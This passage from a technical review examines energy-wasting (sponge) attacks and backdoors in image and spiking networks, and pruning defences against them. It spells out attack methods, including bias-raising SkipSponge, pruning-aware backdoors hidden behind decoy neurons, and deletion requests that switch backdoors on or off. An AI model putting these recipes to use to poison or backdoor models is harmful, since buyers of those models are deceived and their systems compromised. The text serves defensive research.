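| Network | Chip skips nothing | Chip skips zero activations | Chip skips zero activations and zero weights |
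|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Attacked | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Honest, weights pruned | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Attacked, weights pruned | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Honest, neurons removed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attacked, neurons removed | 10 | 10 | 10 |

On a chip that skips multiplications when either the weight or the activation is zero, weight pruning saves four multiplications in each network. The attacked network still needs six more than the honest one, so pruning compresses it but removes none of the excess. On a chip that skips only zero activations, weight pruning saves nothing in either network.

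Removing the two neurons eliminates the extra computation caused by the attack. On either chip that skips zeros, the attacked network goes from 20 multiplications to 10 and the honest one from 14 to 10. Four of the ten multiplications saved in the attacked network therefore come from compression, and the other six from removing the attack. On a chip that skips nothing, the attack added no multiplications, so all the savings come from compression. The desktop graphics card that Hasan and colleagues used is probably a chip of this kind.

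The buyer can also finish the job that weight pruning began. A neuron without incoming weights outputs a constant, and *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* shows how to move that constant into the biases of the next layer:

new bias = old bias + outgoing weight × max(0, bias of the disconnected neuron)

If neuron 3 feeds the next layer through a weight of 0.5, the buyer adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the receiving neuron's bias. After doing the same for neuron 3's other two connections, the buyer can delete the neuron without changing the pruned network's predictions. Deleting neurons 3 and 4 this way reduces the attacked network to 10 multiplications. In a layer with hundreds of inputs, however, pruning half the weights will rarely disconnect a neuron completely, so this clean-up may remove little.

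Biases cause the same problem in image networks. *Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022) points out that zeroing a channel's weights may not make its output zero, because a later step can add a bias. Pruning the channel therefore requires zeroing that bias too.

### Which neurons does pruning remove?

The worked example favours neuron pruning because the two neurons that the attack activates also have the smallest weights, which the sponge loss does not guarantee. Suppose an attack raises the number of active neurons in a layer from 50 to 90 out of 100, and pruning removes ten neurons regardless of whether they are active. On average, the unattacked layer keeps 45 active neurons and the attacked layer keeps 81. Pruning 10% of the neurons therefore removes only 10% of the excess, reducing it from 40 to 36, and the attacked layer still has 1.8 times as many active neurons as the unattacked one.

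An attacker who expects pruning could make it harder by giving the extra active neurons large weights. Gu and colleagues note that researchers have not tested pruning against energy attacks designed to withstand it. Results for attacks that raise biases are less encouraging than those of Hasan and colleagues. Te Lintelo and colleagues found that fine-pruning failed against theirs unless the defender specifically targeted the biases.

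Hasan and colleagues plan to test more kinds of hardware. A simpler experiment, which needs no power meter, would be to count the active neurons in the clean and attacked networks on the same samples, before and after pruning. If pruning removes the attack, the attacked network's count should fall to about that of the pruned clean network. If both counts fall by the same proportion, pruning has only made the networks smaller.

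## Energy attacks made by editing a finished model, and four defences

Sponge poisoning changes every weight in a network, so a defender has no obvious place to start a repair. SkipSponge, which te Lintelo and colleagues published in final form in September 2025, makes a finished network waste energy by changing only its biases. A defender who knows the method can therefore focus repairs on the biases. The paper tests four defences against both attacks, including a form of fine-pruning that targets biases.

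### Raising biases within an accuracy limit

The attacker needs the network's parameters, a small sample of data and a way to measure energy use and accuracy. A dishonest contractor has all of these, and so does someone who downloads a popular model, alters it and uploads the copy.

In SkipSponge, the attacker runs the sample through the network and records each neuron's totals just before ReLU. The attacker starts with the bias whose totals are lowest on average, since those produce the most zeros, and raises it in steps. In the main experiments, each step was half a standard deviation of the totals, up to two standard deviations altogether. After each step, the attacker measures energy use and accuracy again. If energy use has fallen, or accuracy has dropped by more than a set limit (5 percentage points in the main experiments), the attacker undoes the step and moves on to the next bias.

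Most of the extra energy use came from the first few layers, because an image network uses one bias for a whole channel, and channels have more outputs in early layers. When VGG-16 processes images of 32 by 32 pixels, a bias in the first layer affects 1,024 outputs, while one in the last convolutional layer affects four. The attack also needs very little data. Five CIFAR-10 images were enough to raise VGG-16's energy ratio by 3.3%. Using 1% of the training set raised it by 4.0%, and larger samples never raised it by more than 4.5%.

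Te Lintelo and colleagues tested SkipSponge and sponge poisoning on the same 15 combinations of network and task. SkipSponge raised the energy ratio by 1.4% to 13.1%, and sponge poisoning raised it by 0.1% to 38.6%. SkipSponge did better on image generators and handwritten digits but was much weaker on harder classification tasks. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, SkipSponge raised the ratio by 3.0% and lowered accuracy by five points, while sponge poisoning raised the ratio by 22.6% and lowered accuracy by one point. When the researchers limited SkipSponge to a one-point accuracy loss, it raised the ratio by only 2.1%.

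The 22.6% is close to the 22% that Cinà and colleagues reported for the same network, images and attack strength, and far above the 0.6% that Brachemi Meftah and colleagues measured. The two similar results are not fully independent, because te Lintelo's group used the original attack code and the same kind of chip simulator. They also point out that the zero-skipping accelerators in earlier sponge research existed only as simulated designs.

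### Four defences and a budget for lost accuracy

In the simplest of the four defences, random noise, the defender adds small random numbers to the parameters, hoping to disturb the attacker's changes more than the network's useful parameters. Clipping limits extreme values. For example, if a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 1.0, the defender might shrink the range to 60% of that, giving −0.48 to 0.6, and move any weight outside it to the nearest limit. The other two defences are fine-pruning and fine-tuning with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters.

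For noise, clipping and the pruning step of fine-pruning, te Lintelo and colleagues strengthened the defence until the network's accuracy had fallen by 5%. This loss is in addition to any caused by the attack. ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet scored 57% when clean and 52% after SkipSponge, so a defence taken to the limit would leave it at about 47%. Both kinds of retraining lasted for 5% of the original number of epochs.

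Noise and clipping normally target the weights of convolutional layers. The researchers tested both defences in this form, then adapted them to the biases that feed ReLU layers. The adapted noise can only lower a bias, and the adapted clipping caps positive biases. The researchers ran fine-pruning only in an adapted form, which sets positive biases to zero.

### Why zeroing a negative bias can waste energy

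Pruning usually removes something from a network's computation, but zeroing a negative bias can add to it, because this raises the neuron's total and can turn a zero output into a nonzero one. In the invented example below, two neurons each process four images, and the attacker raises both biases by 1.5.

| | Weighted sums on the four images | Honest bias | Active on | Attacked bias | Active on | Active on, with bias set to zero |
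|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | −1.9, −0.7, −0.3, 0.9 | −0.5 | 1 image | 1.0 | 3 images | 1 image |
| Neuron B | −0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 2.4 | −2.0 | 1 image | −0.5 | 3 images | 3 images |

Zeroing the bias of neuron A undoes the attack. Zeroing the bias of neuron B achieves nothing if the attacker has already raised it. In an honest network, zeroing B's bias would make the neuron active on three images instead of one, which is the damage the attacker wanted. Te Lintelo and colleagues therefore prune only positive biases.

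However, their rule has a gap, because the attacked bias of neuron B is still below zero. Neither pruning nor a cap on positive biases would change it, although noise that lowers every bias would. The researchers do not report how many of the biases raised by SkipSponge stay negative. If many do, that would help explain why some of the repairs below are so incomplete.

### Noise and clipping

Adding noise to convolutional weights changed the energy increase by at most half a percentage point in 28 tests covering both attacks. Clipping the weights helped some autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. But in 13 of 16 tests on image classifiers, the clipped network used slightly more energy than before. This may be because clipping raises the most negative weights as well as lowering the largest.

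The versions aimed at biases did much better against SkipSponge. The table shows how far each network's energy ratio exceeded a clean network's, before and after treatment. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits, and StarGAN is a generator that edits photographs of faces.

| Attack | Network and task | Untreated | Noise on biases | Clipped biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipSponge | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 0.8% | −0.1% |
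| SkipSponge | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 4.0% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| SkipSponge | VGG-16, MNIST | 11.8% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| SkipSponge | Autoencoder, MNIST | 13.1% | 12.8% | 12.5% |
| SkipSponge | StarGAN, ageing faces | 4.8% | 2.1% | −2.2% |
| Sponge poisoning | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 22.6% | 22.7% |
| Sponge poisoning | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 32.6% | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Sponge poisoning | VGG-16, MNIST | 8.9% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

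Noise removed 90% of the excess energy use from VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 (1 − 0.4/4.0), and clipping removed all of it from ResNet-18. But the two largest increases from SkipSponge, both on handwritten digits, hardly changed. The bias defences did almost nothing against sponge-poisoned classifiers, except that clipping worked very well on VGG-16 with digits. Te Lintelo and colleagues say the defences generally failed because sponge poisoning alters all of a network's parameters, so correcting the biases leaves most of the attack in place.

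These percentages probably overstate how well the defences work, because the baseline is always an untreated clean network. After clipping, StarGAN had a lower energy ratio than an unattacked generator, so clipping must do more than reverse the attacker's changes.

The tables for noise and clipping contain no accuracies, so the best guide to how much accuracy these defences lose is the budget of about 5 points. That is a lot for a buyer to give up to remove a 3% or 4% increase in energy use, particularly if she treats the model as a precaution and it turns out that it had not been attacked.

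### Fine-pruning the biases

Fine-pruning has an advantage over noise and clipping because its retraining can recover lost accuracy. In the next table, the honest accuracies come from the paper's main results and the other figures from its fine-pruning results.

| Attack | Network and images | Accuracy: honest | Attacked | Fine-pruned | Energy increase: attacked | Fine-pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
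| SkipSponge | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92% | 87% | 91% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| SkipSponge | ResNet-18, GTSRB | 93% | 88% | 93% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| SkipSponge | VGG-16, MNIST | 99% | 94% | 98% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Sponge poisoning | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92% | 91% | 91% | 22.6% | 22.7% |
| Sponge poisoning | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 89% | 75% | 32.6% | 31.6% |
| Sponge poisoning | VGG-16, GTSRB | 88% | 74% | 51% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
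| Sponge poisoning | VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 55% | 44% | 52% | 38.6% | 37.8% |

Fine-pruning worked best for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where it removed 73% of the excess energy use that SkipSponge had added and restored accuracy to within a point of the unattacked network's. On traffic signs, ResNet-18 regained all of its lost accuracy but used slightly more energy than before fine-pruning. The buyer would still be better off, since five points of accuracy probably matter more to her than 3.8% of the energy ratio.

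Fine-pruning never removed more than about an eighth of the excess energy use from a sponge-poisoned classifier. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10 it removed 3%, and accuracy fell by 14 points. On traffic signs it removed nothing, and the share of signs classified correctly fell from about three quarters to half. The sign-flipped retraining that Cinà and colleagues tested can adjust every weight. It removed 88% of the excess from VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, though it may have used far more computation.

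The large accuracy losses are hard to explain. The 5% budget applied to the pruning step, and the retraining that followed should have raised accuracy. Either the last round of pruning overshot the budget or the retraining lowered accuracy. VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet instead gained eight points, while its energy use barely changed. Because the results are so erratic, a loss of 14 or 23 points may not be typical of pruning biases.

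Some of the starting accuracies also differ between the paper's tables, though this doesn't affect the energy figures. The main results list the sponge-poisoned VGG-16 at 86% on CIFAR-10 and the SkipSponge version at 89%, while the fine-pruning results swap the two figures. The sponge-poisoned network therefore lost either 11 or 14 points, depending on which table is right. For the SkipSponge version of VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the starting accuracy is 50% in one table and 55% in the other. It ended at 55%, so fine-pruning either restored five points or left the accuracy unchanged.

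Sponge poisoning is also easier to spot than SkipSponge. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, sponge poisoning raised the share of active neurons by 10 to 50 percentage points in every layer, and to more than 99% in some. SkipSponge left some layers unchanged and raised others by only a few points. A buyer who counts active neurons might therefore notice sponge poisoning even without a clean network for comparison, but repairing the biases would do little to fix it. She would be more likely to miss SkipSponge, which those repairs can sometimes fix.

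### Damage to image generators

A generator has no accuracy in the ordinary sense, so te Lintelo and colleagues compared the attacked generator's images with those of a clean one using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 when two images are identical. After SkipSponge, StarGAN's images had an SSIM of 0.95.

Fine-pruning cut the energy increase from 4.8% to 1.3% when StarGAN changed the age of faces, and from 5.3% to 1.2% when it turned hair black, but similarity fell to 0.84 and 0.80 respectively. The researchers show that images with a similarity of 0.80 or less are blurry, with oversaturated backgrounds, and conclude that this damage makes the defence unusable.

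The evidence for that conclusion is stronger for the hair task than for ageing. The sponge-poisoned StarGAN scored 0.84 before any defence, and the paper describes its images as having no noticeable defects. But in a survey, 47 people compared an image from the clean generator with one from each attacked version, and in 87% of answers they judged the SkipSponge image closer to the clean one than the sponge-poisoned image was. A fall from 0.95 to 0.84 is therefore probably visible side by side, but someone who sees only the final picture might not mind it.

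Clipping the biases looks like a better repair for StarGAN. It removed the whole energy increase on both tasks, and if the 5% budget applied to image similarity as it did to accuracy, similarity should have stayed at about 0.90. The paper's warning that a defender cannot easily repair the generator without visible damage fits its fine-pruning results better than its clipping results.

Fine-pruning did less visible harm to some of the other image networks. In a sponge-poisoned autoencoder for handwritten digits, it cut the energy increase from 4.4% to 1.8% and raised the similarity score from 0.93 to 0.94. Sponge poisoning lowered the similarity score of CGAN, a generator of handwritten digits, to 0.49 but added only 0.1% to its energy ratio, too small an increase to be worth repairing.

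### Fine-tuning with L2 regularisation

L2 regularisation shrinks every parameter a little at each step of training. For a parameter w, with learning rate η, penalty r and slope g of the prediction error, one step is:

new w = (1 − ηr) · w − ηg

Te Lintelo and colleagues expected the penalty to reduce the large biases that keep neurons active. They tried six values of r, from 0.00000001 to 1. Strong penalties could reduce the energy increase or push energy use below a clean network's, but accuracy fell whenever the attack weakened.

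The formula helps explain the loss of accuracy, because a penalty of 1 erases what the network has learned along with the attack. At the learning rate of 0.1 that the researchers used for training on CIFAR-10, each parameter keeps 90% of its value after one step and about 0.5% after 50 of the 98 steps in one pass through the data, unless training to reduce the prediction error restores it.

L2 regularisation is also poorly suited to stopping these attacks, because shrinking a layer's weights and biases evenly makes its outputs smaller without turning them into zeros, so a zero-skipping chip saves no extra energy. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is −0.3 and the attacker has given it a bias of 0.4, for a total of 0.1. Halving its weights and bias gives −0.15 + 0.2 = 0.05, and the neuron is still active. This may partly explain why the strongest penalty made sponge-poisoned networks on CIFAR-10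 use more energy, even as it ruined their accuracy.

These experiments also help to separate the effects of pruning and fine-tuning within fine-pruning. With the smallest penalty, L2 regularisation is nearly the same as plain fine-tuning. If accuracy fell whenever the attack weakened, then brief fine-tuning that preserved accuracy probably did not weaken the attack. In that case, zeroing the biases would account for most of the energy saving on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, and retraining would account for the recovered accuracy. Running fine-pruning without its pruning step would have settled the question, but the researchers did not do this.

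### Comparison with pruning on wearable sensors

Hasan and colleagues concluded that pruning is a robust defence against sponge attacks, whereas te Lintelo and colleagues state in their abstract that defences against poisoning are ineffective unless the defender adjusts them to lower biases. The experiments behind these seemingly incompatible conclusions hardly overlap. Hasan's group removed weights and neurons, while te Lintelo's group removed positive biases and left the neurons and their weights in place until the retraining.

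Gu and colleagues say the SkipSponge paper shows that the attack survives fine-pruning unless the defender adapts the defence to the altered biases. In that paper, te Lintelo and colleagues predicted this result for ordinary fine-pruning but did not test it. They argued that fine-pruning normally acts on the last convolutional layer, while the extra energy use arises in earlier layers. The argument is sound for the pruning step, since deleting channels at the end of a network cannot change the outputs of earlier layers. It is weaker for the retraining step, which can change weights in any layer, and it does not apply if the defender also prunes the early layers.

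Ordinary fine-pruning will probably also help little because the method that Liu and colleagues designed for backdoors removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. An energy attack makes more neurons active on those inputs, so the extra active neurons would be among the last it removed. This objection does not apply to magnitude pruning, which ignores activity.

The attacks differ as well. Hasan and colleagues describe their threat model as "well aligned" with SkipSponge, but they trained their networks with the sponge loss, so their results should be compared with those for sponge poisoning. Bias pruning did badly against sponge poisoning, probably because most of the damage lay outside the biases. That failure does not show whether removing whole neurons would work. The tests of noise and clipping on convolutional weights do not show this either, because noise moves weights in random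 directions and clipping mainly changes the largest ones, while magnitude pruning deletes the smallest.

The same pruned network could look repaired in one study and untouched in the other because they measure energy differently. The simulator behind the SkipSponge results counts savings only from zero activations, so zeroed weights would lower its estimate only if they made neurons output zero. The energy ratio can also miss the savings from a smaller network. CodeCarbon, which Hasan's group used, would record those savings even if the attack remained.

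To compare the two approaches properly, someone would have to prune weights and neurons throughout both sponge-poisoned and clean image classifiers, and report total energy as well as the ratio. The experiment would need little new work, because Te Lintelo's group has published its code and its networks already include sponge-poisoned and clean versions of ResNet-18 and VGG-16.

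## Removing inactive neurons from image classifiers with backdoors

Fine-pruning did little against most energy attacks, but Liu and colleagues designed it in 2018 to remove backdoors. A backdoor only has to work when its trigger appears, so the neurons that implement it may be inactive on other inputs, which would make them easy to find and delete.

The idea came from *BadNets*. Gu and colleagues compared the activity of their traffic-sign networks on clean and triggered images and found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons in that layer. Liu and colleagues saw similar neurons in a face-recognition network and a speech network. They concluded that such networks have spare capacity and that training on triggered examples uses it.

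The pruning stage works only if the backdoor sits in a limited set of neurons and clean inputs leave those neurons inactive. If clean inputs also activate those neurons, ranking neurons by their activity will not find the backdoor.

### The procedure

1. Run clean validation inputs through the network and record the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average and measure accuracy on the validation set again.
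3. Continue in order of increasing activity until accuracy has fallen by a set amount, which was 4% in the experiments.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

A "neuron" here is a whole channel. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because pruning there affects the network's behaviour more than pruning earlier layers.

The invented averages below show what the ranking can and cannot find. The last two columns describe an attacker who expects pruning.

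| Neuron | Ordinary backdoor: clean images | Triggered images | Pruning-aware backdoor: clean images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With the ordinary backdoor, deleting neuron 1 changes nothing. Deleting neuron 2 disables the backdoor and hardly affects accuracy. Deleting neuron 3 starts to lower accuracy, so the buyer stops pruning. Liu and colleagues observed roughly these three phases in all three of their networks. The buyer sees only the accuracy, so she can't tell when the backdoor is gone and has to keep pruning until accuracy falls.

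### Faces, spoken digits and traffic signs

The face-recognition network identified 1,283 people. Its trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, which made the network identify any wearer as one chosen person. The speech network recognised spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it output the next digit up. The traffic-sign network sorted signs into three categories, and the Post-it trigger from *BadNets* made it choose either of the two wrong ones.

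Pruning alone, with the 4% limit, lowered the attack success rate from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. The backdoors failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were removed. A buyer who pruned lightly to save computation, at the 10% to 50% rates Hasan and colleagues used on wearable sensors, would probably have left all three backdoors in place.

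### An attacker who expects pruning

Liu and colleagues then designed an attack to defeat their own defence. The attacker trains a network on clean data and deletes its inactive neurons. Next, the attacker trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the remaining neurons have to learn both the task and the backdoor. If they cannot learn both, the attacker restores a neuron and tries again.

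The buyer expects a network of the agreed size, so the attacker finally restores all the deleted neurons with their original weights and lowers their biases to keep them idle. These decoys have the same weights as in an honestly trained network, where they would also be idle, so inspecting them reveals nothing suspicious.

In the resulting face network, about 84% of the layer's neurons were inactive on both clean and triggered images. Pruning eventually disabled the backdoor, but by then clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. On speech, reducing attack success to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the old attack. On traffic signs, pruning lowered accuracy, but attack success stayed high. On an unpruned network, the new attack was almost as successful as the old one, matching it on faces and speech and reaching 90% instead of 99% on traffic signs.

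The attack works because the same neuron can represent both a feature of clean inputs and the trigger. A ReLU neuron can output any positive value, so a moderate output could represent part of a face and a very high output the trigger, as in neuron 3 of the table. Liu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate.

### Why fine-tuning follows pruning

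Fine-tuning on clean data can change a neuron only if some clean input activates it. For an incoming weight wᵢ that multiplies an input xᵢ, the slope that training follows is:

slope for wᵢ = xᵢ × slope for the neuron's output, if the neuron is active

slope for wᵢ = 0, if the neuron is idle

The slopes for an idle neuron's outgoing weights are also zero, because those weights multiply an output of zero. Fine-tuning should therefore miss a backdoor in idle neurons, which pruning removes, but it should reach a backdoor in the shared neurons that pruning leaves in place. Liu and colleagues combined the two methods so that an attacker couldn't protect the backdoor by choosing which neurons to put it in.

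| Task | Attack | Accuracy: untreated | Fine-tuned | Fine-pruned | Attack success: untreated | Fine-tuned | Fine-pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 97.4% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
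| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 84.9% | 85.7% | 87.3% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 82.0% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and it eliminated or nearly eliminated the backdoors in the face and speech networks. Fine-tuning took a few minutes on powerful graphics cards.

The repair was less complete for traffic signs. Any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker in this test, and the 28.8% success rate means that the repaired network classified about 62% of triggered signs correctly, compared with 87% of clean ones. The network without a backdoor in *BadNets* scored about 9% on the same measure, so a good part of the backdoor probably survived.

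Fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary backdoor from the face network, which doesn't fit the explanation that clean images leave the backdoor neurons inactive, so fine-tuning shouldn't change them. Perhaps a few clean images did activate these neurons, or retraining the later layers was enough to stop them from affecting the network's output.

Against the pruning-aware speech attack, fine-tuning alone left attack success at 52%, while pruning and fine-tuning together reduced it to 0%. This is also puzzling, because pruning should have made no difference to fine-tuning if it had removed only decoys. A possible explanation is that pruning continues until accuracy falls, so it must remove some neurons that contribute to accuracy as well as the decoys. Those neurons may have carried part of the backdoor.

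Even so, fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row, so a buyer relying on these results would choose it whatever attack she expected. Liu and colleagues did not claim that it would always work. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose, and they could not rule out weights whose backdoor would survive training on clean data. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, but did not test how much noise was needed.

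### Later tests of the full method

Later results for fine-pruning vary widely between attacks. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) tested it on a version of ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, using the common set-up from *BackdoorBench*, a public collection of attacks and defences. In this set-up, the attacker doctors 10% of the training images. Attack success fell from 90% to 1% for WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and from 98% to 26% for SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern. It fell only from 95% to 57% for *BadNets*, which adds a simple patch.

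*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports a much better result for *BadNets* with the same type of network, images and poisoning rate. Fine-pruning reduced attack success to 5% or less in all 11 runs. The recovery training lasted 100 epochs, but it is not clear whether this explains the difference.

In the same study, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a related method called NAD almost always failed against four other attacks, whose triggers spread across the whole image (a faint reflection, for example). Together, the three methods removed the backdoor in 1 of 69 cases. Each method had 23 attempts, so fine-pruning succeeded at most once. The same methods succeeded in 21 of 24 cases against WaNet, whose trigger also covers the whole image, so coverage alone doesn't explain the failures.

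The success of the three methods also depends on how the attacker trains the network. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is usually lowered during training. With this schedule, the methods removed the *BadNets* backdoor in all 33 cases. When Xu and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, the methods succeeded in only 15. An attacker could deliberately choose a constant rate, although it lowered the accuracy of a comparable clean model from 93.7% to 91.1%.

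Xu and colleagues also applied each defence to a model without a working backdoor, a control missing from most of the energy experiments. They trained this model in the same way as the attacked one, but with at most ten doctored images. Fine-pruning lowered its accuracy by 1.05 points on average. In another set of runs on models without backdoors, accuracy fell by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when she had all of it. Someone who downloads a model and has only a small sample of clean data would therefore lose the most accuracy to a precaution that may be unnecessary.

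On clean models trained with the constant learning rate, fine-pruning instead raised accuracy by 1.7 to 2.0 points, because the original training was incomplete and fine-pruning trained the models further. This extra training, rather than removal of the backdoor, may also explain the gains on traffic signs in the 2018 experiments.

Object detectors, which locate things in an image as well as name them, appear harder to clean. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei et al., 2026) tested pruning alone, fine-tuning alone, fine-pruning and a more elaborate form of fine-tuning on three modern detectors. Some backdoors made the detector miss an object, while others made it mislabel one. Even the best of the four defences left a median attack success rate of 94.5% on everyday photographs and 65.3% on traffic signs. The defender had only 500 clean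 photographs or 100 clean images of signs, which may have been too few.

Ranking neurons by their activity is less informative in vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks. They usually use smooth activation functions, so few neurons output exactly zero. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a backdoor for these networks that works like a logic gate, and the neurons forming the gate are active on clean images. Pruning reached its accuracy limit after deleting only 3.49% of the candidate neurons, which lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 74.4% but left the gate in place. According to the paper, fine-tuning after pruning could restore accuracy but not remove the backdoor.

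### Correctly labelled poison in spiking networks

The attacks in the 2018 experiments gave triggered examples false labels. An attacker can also leave the labels correct and add the trigger only to examples of the target class, so that the network learns to associate the trigger with that class. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) did this in spiking networks, whose neurons accumulate input over time and send a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. The inputs were recordings from cameras that register changes in brightness. The trigger altered only the timing of those changes, and in the strongest cases it worked on every triggered recording.

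Riaño and colleagues ranked the neurons in the last spiking layer before the output by how often they fired on 2,000 clean recordings. They then pruned about 1% of the layer at a time, starting with the neurons that fired least, until accuracy had fallen by four points. They tested two types of network on three datasets, with three training runs each.

Attack success did not change in three of the six combinations. In the other three it fell by 12, 25 and 28 points, with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 points, so the largest fall is hard to distinguish from no effect.

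Riaño and colleagues explain this by the fact that correctly labelled poison doesn't change the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean inputs already use. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the attacks in *BadNets* also worked through the training data alone but produced neurons dedicated to the trigger. The correct labels are a more plausible cause. Every poisoned recording belongs to the target class, so the network can use neurons that already recognise that class to detect the trigger.

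The type of network may also matter. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) argues that nearly every neuron in a spiking network is indispensable, because the exact timing of the pulses carries the information. Repeating the pruning test on the same networks with falsely labelled poison would help separate the two explanations.

### Backdoors that machine unlearning switches on or off

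Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model, usually because someone has asked for their data to be deleted. An attacker who contributed some of the training data can misuse deletion requests. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who uses such a request to erase a backdoor after the attack, so that investigators find nothing. On CIFAR-10, unlearning 250 images lowered attack success from 98% to 25% with one method and to 4% with another.

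Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, used unlearning to activate a backdoor instead of removing one. Their attacker submits two sets of correctly labelled images, one that teaches the network the trigger and one that suppresses its effect. The trained model passes inspection, with an attack success rate of about 13% on CIFAR-10. After the owner unlearns 250 of the suppressing images at the attacker's request, the rate rises to 88%. The unlearning also lowers clean accuracy from 93% to 83%, which an attentive owner might notice.

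Both groups pruned neurons in order of their activity on clean images. Song and colleagues tested the model before erasing the backdoor and found that accuracy and attack success both stayed high through much of the pruning, then dropped sharply together. Zhao and colleagues found much the same after switching their backdoor on. Many neurons were evidently idle on both clean and triggered images, but there was no stage at which pruning had removed the backdoor and spared accuracy. The pruning-aware attacker of 2018 had to use decoys to produce this pattern, which appeared here without them.

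The two studies share authors, datasets and much of the method for designing triggers, so they provide less support than two independent studies would. Both used correctly labelled poison, so they don't show how pruning would perform against falsely labelled poison that unlearning activates.

When Zhao and colleagues pruned their model before the backdoor was activated, attack success was already low and stayed low, so the test could not show whether pruning helped. They did not then carry out the unlearning on the pruned model, which would have shown whether a deletion request can still activate the backdoor after an owner prunes a model on delivery.

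### Tests that stopped after pruning

Riaño and colleagues say they left out the fine-tuning stage. The two unlearning studies call their defence fine-pruning but describe only deleting neurons. All three studies are therefore much stronger evidence against the assumption that backdoor neurons are idle than against the full method of pruning and fine-tuning.

Riaño and colleagues expect that fine-tuning would have restored accuracy without removing a backdoor that pruning had failed to isolate. The 2018 results suggest otherwise, since pruning followed by fine-tuning completely removed the pruning-aware backdoors from the face and speech networks, even though pruning had failed to isolate them too. If correctly labelled poison also puts the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs activate, fine-tuning can at least change the weights involved. But all 69 cases in *TARE* included further training,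 and all but one of those repairs failed, so adding fine-tuning might not have made the defence work.

A backdoor that survives pruning by this ranking may still sit in a small number of neurons. Researchers who know the trigger can look for these neurons by measuring how much each neuron's output changes when the trigger appears. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that deleting the neurons with the largest changes weakened every established attack it examined, but also introduces a new attack that avoids creating such neurons. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger cannot make this measurement, so later pruning methods try to estimate from clean data which neurons the trigger affects most. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports that even recent methods identify only a limited share of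 them.

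## Searching for the neurons that carry a backdoor

Fine-pruning can miss backdoor neurons that are active on clean images, so later methods look for other signs that a buyer can measure without the trigger. These include how easily a neuron causes errors and how strongly it can react to small changes in the input.

### Neurons that cause errors when disturbed

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found that small changes to a network's neurons do more harm if the network has a backdoor. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, which for a ReLU neuron gives:

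output = max(0, (1 + δ) × weighted sum + (1 + ξ) × bias)

They then searched for the values of δ and ξ, within ±ε, that caused the most errors on clean images. With the same ε, two backdoored networks made more errors than one without a backdoor. The backdoored networks mostly misclassified images as the attacker's target class, although no image contained a trigger.

For example, suppose a backdoor neuron has a weighted sum of 2.0 on a clean image and a bias of −2.1. Its total is −0.1, so it outputs zero. If ε is 0.4, the search can enlarge the weights by 40% and shrink the bias by 40%. The total becomes 2.8 − 1.26 = 1.54, and the neuron responds as if the trigger were there.

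Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) gives each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and chooses the values that minimise:

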